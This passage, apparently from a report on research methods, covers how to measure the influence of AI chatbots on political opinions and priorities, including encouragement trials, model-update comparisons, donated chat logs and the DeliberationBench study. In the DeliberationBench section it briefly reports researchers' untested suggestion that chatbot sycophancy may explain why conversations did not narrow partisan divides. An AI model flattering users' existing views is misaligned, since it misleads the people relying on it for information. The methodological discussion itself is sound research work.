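Even a huge sample must include people who have not been exposed to the message, for comparison. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Many of the rest read AI summaries above their search results. People who avoid both chatbots and AI summaries are becoming fewer and less typical.

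A real effect is harder to detect when both groups use the chatbot at similar rates. In the worked example, a persuasion rate of 10% produced a 2-point difference because one group used the chatbot much more than the other. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other used it, the same rate would produce a difference of a quarter of a point, and detecting that would take 64 times as many people. If both groups used it equally, the comparison would show no difference, however persuasive the chatbot was.

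Talk between people can also hide the effect. In the earlier example, a chatbot moves one of five friends by 10 points, and the five then talk until they agree. If that friend is in the experiment's chatbot group and the other four are in its comparison group, the measured effect is zero, because all five move by the same amount in the end.

A third problem arises when a chatbot shifts everyone's opinion at once. If an update removed the revenue estimate from every answer about the tax, opposition might rise by the same amount among farmers and nurses, Democrats and Republicans. Comparing these groups would not reveal the change. Researchers could compare opinion with the previous month's, but as Bartels warned, something else may have happened in the meantime. If the finance minister had also resigned over the tax, they could not tell how much of the change her resignation caused.

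Measuring chatbots' influence is harder because researchers don't know what chatbots have told people. The answers are in private accounts, and few users could accurately repeat what they read three weeks ago.

### Encouraging random people to use a chatbot

Researchers can keep Hovland's random assignment without a captive audience by encouraging a randomly chosen group to use a chatbot and leaving everyone else alone. People in both groups then decide whether to use it. Dividing the difference in opinion between the groups by the difference in use gives the effect on the people who used the chatbot because of the encouragement.

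A trial of this kind is under way in Benin. Eke and colleagues planned to recruit about 3,000 students at two public universities before the presidential election of 12 April (*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, 2026). A third received nothing. The researchers paid for the others to use a general chatbot through WhatsApp and gave half of them a fact-checking chatbot too. They collect usage logs and ask students which policy issues matter to them, what they know and how they voted, so the trial can test both persuasion and agenda-setting.

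Benin also has an advantage over richer countries because only 32% of its people have internet access. Encouragement can therefore change what someone knows about an election much more than it could where half of adults already use chatbots, although university students will be more connected than most. Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur would expect larger effects where people have few other sources, so the results may not apply to a voter in Ohio.

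With 1,000 students in each group, the trial can't reliably detect small effects. Under the same assumptions as before, it could detect a difference of about 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If encouragement raised chatbot use by 40 percentage points, the average effect on the additional users would have to be nearly 5 points for the trial to detect it. The trial encourages chatbot use by offering prizes for current-affairs quizzes, but a student may also read a newspaper to prepare for a quiz and change her mind because of what she reads there.

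In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters around the November 2024 election to research ballot measures with either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide or a digital version of the guide itself. The chatbot's users got better at answering in-depth questions. Giving the comparison group the guide comes closer to measuring what a chatbot adds than giving it nothing to read, because a voter without a chatbot would probably have looked somewhere else. The findings apply less well to everyday chatbots, which are not confined to an official guide.

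Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan for a larger trial that would give 12,000 people in Latin America different AI tools and news reports and follow their opinions for several weeks. The registry still listed the trial as in development in September 2026. It would divide people into 20 groups of about 600, which is too few per group to detect small differences between any two tools.

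Researchers can use any of these designs without a developer's cooperation. Where almost everyone already uses chatbots, they could instead pay a random group to stop for a month. A null result would need careful interpretation, though, because people who stop using a chatbot still remember what it told them. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off did not.

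### Releases and updates as natural experiments

DellaVigna and Kaplan could study Fox News because it reached some towns before others. Campaigns can create such differences in timing deliberately. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a candidate for governor of Texas who let researchers randomly choose which media markets would see his ads early and which late. Daily interviews showed that the ads improved voters' opinions of him.

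Companies release some AI products in one country before another, though rarely one town at a time. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used the release of Google's AI summaries to study activity on Reddit. It compared ordinary forums with adult ones and found that the ordinary forums gained about 10% more comments a day after the American launch in May 2024. The main analysis used the international expansion in August as the start date, so its "before" period included about two and a half months when American users were already seeing the summaries. The study therefore tested both dates. It didn't measure opinions, but a similar study of opinions would face the same overlap.

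Model updates offer more opportunities, because they happen several times a year and can change the answers while the users stay the same. Researchers could interview a new random sample every day and compare users with non-users before and after each update. With 200 interviews a day for 30 days before and 30 days after an update, and half of respondents using chatbots, they could detect a change among users that was about 2.6 points larger than the change among non-users. They could therefore detect the effect of a drastic change in a model, but not the half-point lean in the earlier examples.

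An update may also change both a chatbot's answers and how users feel about it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts from equal periods before and after model releases and found a backlash when OpenAI moved users to GPT-5. If annoyed users trust the new model less or switch to a rival, a change in their opinions could come from the backlash rather than from anything the model wrote about politics.

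A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving a new version to a random half of its users first. With a million people in each half, even a 2% survey response rate would yield 20,000 answers per half, enough to detect a difference of 0.7 points. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's cooperation.

Outsiders can alter what users see in other ways. Scientific American describes a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they read, without the company's permission. An extension could add the revenue estimate to a random half of a volunteer's chatbot answers about the tax, although it would miss anything she read in a phone app. Researchers can also build their own chatbot and vary one feature. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, a registered trial, has an AI interview people about Donald Trump's policies on trade and the economy, then help them predict his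 approval ratings. The AI has access to the interview for only some participants, so any difference between the groups comes from the AI having information about the person's views.

### Randomising whole groups of friends

To measure how friends spread or counteract a chatbot's influence, researchers would have to assign groups rather than individuals. They could recruit groups of five friends and encourage one member to use a chatbot in some groups, all five in others, and no one in the rest. If the friends of a single user changed their views more than people in the groups with no encouragement did, the chatbot's influence would have spread. If single users lost their new opinions faster than users whose friends had also used the chatbot, that would be good evidence that friends influence people to return to their old opinions.

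This requires fewer people than it might seem when the direct effect is large. In the example of the five friends, the average movement is 2 points per person. Friends resemble each other, so five of them provide less information than five strangers. If the correlation between friends' opinions is 0.2, the sample has to be 1.8 times as large as a sample of strangers, and detecting 2 points would take about 4,400 people, or 880 groups, in each condition.

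No such experiment with political chatbots and real friends seems to exist. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment with some of the same elements. Before a group discussion, some participants prepared with an AI that guided them through their own reasoning, and others prepared with fixed material. Discussion narrowed the gap between a group's two most extreme members by 0.37 scale points in ordinary groups, 0.45 in groups that had prepared with fixed material and 0.56 in groups that had prepared with the AI.

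A study that stopped before the discussion would have missed this difference. The AI had already changed some opinions by then, making people more opposed to facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. So a chatbot can change both the opinions people bring to a discussion and how readily they agree during it.

### Donated conversations and company records

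Researchers can learn what chatbots tell people by asking users for their chat histories. European data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the histories of 300 ChatGPT users, who also answered a survey. The files recorded when each message was sent and which model wrote the reply, information that a study of model updates would need. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) analysed 1,057 complete histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A further 212 Indians also gave their Google searches and YouTube histories.

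Neither project followed political opinions over time. Linking such histories to a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would show who had asked about the tax, what the chatbot answered and whether they later changed their minds. The public collections that Zu analysed can't be linked to a survey this way. For one of them, Zu explains, people could use the models without registering, so researchers can't interview them afterwards.

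The main weakness is that people who donate their chat histories are unusual. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study of 2,884 regular ChatGPT users, all experienced survey-takers. Only 767 completed that study and donated their history. When the researchers went back to those 767, they received 425 histories, or 15% of the original group.

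People who donate their chats can also differ in character from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, people who had used the companion app longer and confided in it more were more likely to donate their chats. The heaviest users and those with higher well-being were less likely to. The study corrected for such differences statistically, but a correction works only for traits that researchers have measured. For example, some people may not donate their chats because they are embarrassed by their political questions.

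People seem more willing to share their data when they think only of political chats. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of the Swiss participants agreed to donate their political chatbot data. They believed the donation was real, although the researchers stored nothing. When offered conditions, many limited the data to academic use and asked for storage in Switzerland or Europe. Agreeing with a click is easier than requesting and uploading years of conversations, so the donation rate in a panel study would probably be much lower.

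A company can avoid this problem because it already has the records. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed users a short survey inside ChatGPT, asking whether it felt more like a tool or a companion, and linked the answers to their accounts. Software then labelled their conversations to protect their privacy, and researchers compared the labels with the survey answers. The same method could show whether people who asked a chatbot about a tax changed their opinion of it, but only if a developer agreed to run the survey and publish the results.

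### Tracking two agendas

Anyone can track whether the public's priorities follow the issues that chatbots emphasize. Each week, researchers would ask the main chatbots the same open questions, such as what matters in the coming election, and record how much of the answers each issue took up. They would also poll people on what they consider the most important problem. The rank correlation used in agenda-setting studies would show how closely the two rankings of issues match, and which ranking changed first would hint at whether the public was following the chatbots or the reverse.

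Any such study also has to track the news over time, because the news can influence both the chatbots and the public. An update that changed a chatbot's emphasis while the news stayed the same would be a much better test. Researchers would then check whether priorities changed among that chatbot's users but not among users of a rival.

Geiß's Norwegian study measured the chatbots' agenda but did not track users' priorities from week to week. Researchers could do both without developers' cooperation, as long as asking the chatbots standard questions is enough. To learn what people saw when they used their own wording and saved memory, researchers would also need users to donate their chat histories. The survey should also ask what comes to mind when people think of the inheritance tax, because a chatbot may make them suddenly concerned about farms even if they rank the tax no higher.

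### DeliberationBench

All of these designs measure how far opinions move. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether opinions move in a direction that people on both sides could accept. It compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

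Four such polls in the United States between 2019 and 2023 provided the standard. They covered 65 proposals on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and his colleagues then had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for about ten minutes on average. Three-quarters discussed an assigned policy topic and were encouraged to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The rest talked about travel. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade, so the experiment is closer to everyday use than most.

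Overall, opinions moved in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The relationship was statistically significant for both the American policy questions and the questions about chatbots. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so answering the questions twice can't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the others. If that similarity holds more widely, competition between companies will do little to cancel a lean that their models share.

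The spread of people's answers on the American policy questions, measured as the standard deviation on a 10-point scale, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 in the polls and did not measurably change with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it. The rise in spread was not quite significantly different from the change in the travel group, so some of it may have had nothing to do with the policy conversations.

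The size of the influence is less certain than its direction. Answers to the American policy questions moved by an average of 0.94, but that figure counts movement either way, and people who answer the same question twice rarely choose the same number. As in most experiments, participants also discussed an assigned subject and gave their opinions right after the conversation.

A match with a deliberative poll is some evidence that a chatbot informs people rather than manipulates them, but it is not proof, because a misleading argument can push people in the same direction as a good one. Hewitt and his colleagues also acknowledge that experts choose the polls' briefing material, that old polls go out of date, and that a chatbot with better information might rightly move people the other way. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A model trained that way could score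 well by leading users to the expected answer.

### What each theory predicts

Measuring several outcomes in the same people and their friends distinguishes theories of chatbot influence more clearly than measuring the size of the effect alone. Severin and Tankard (1979), in *Communications Theories*, list limited, moderate and powerful effects as successive models, which makes the dispute look like one about size.

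The research behind this table is about older media, so parts of the table are inferences about chatbots. "Variance" means how widely opinions differ across the public.

| Theory | Size | Persistence | Spread between people | Issue salience | Variance of opinion | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited effects | Near zero on familiar issues, larger on new ones | New opinions fade, reinforced ones last | Friends pull changed users back | Little change, because users bring their own topics | Rises if both sides grow firmer | Ordinary use moves opponents on familiar issues, and they stay moved for months |
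| Powerful effects | Small per conversation, large with repeated use | Lasts while similar answers continue | Non-users follow what seems to be the common view | Users come to share the chatbot's priorities | Falls as heavy users converge | Heavy use moves people no further than light use, even when all chatbots lean the same way |
| Agenda-setting | Larger on priorities and associations than on opinions | Follows the chatbot's emphasis after a delay | Possible through talk, but not required | Rises for issues the chatbot emphasises | May not change, though priorities become more alike | An update changes the chatbot's emphasis, but not its users' priorities or associations |
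| Gatekeeping | Largest where users have no other source | Lasts until users meet the missing information | Shrinks when friends supply what was left out | Falls for issues the chatbot leaves out | Falls if everyone misses the same facts, rises if each side misses different ones | Adding or removing important facts makes no difference to what users know or think |
| Two-step flow | Small directly, larger through opinion leaders | Lasts if friends accept the new opinion | Large, and reaches people who never use chatbots | Spreads from opinion leaders to their friends | Falls within groups of friends, may rise between them | Users change, but their friends neither change with them nor affect how long it lasts |
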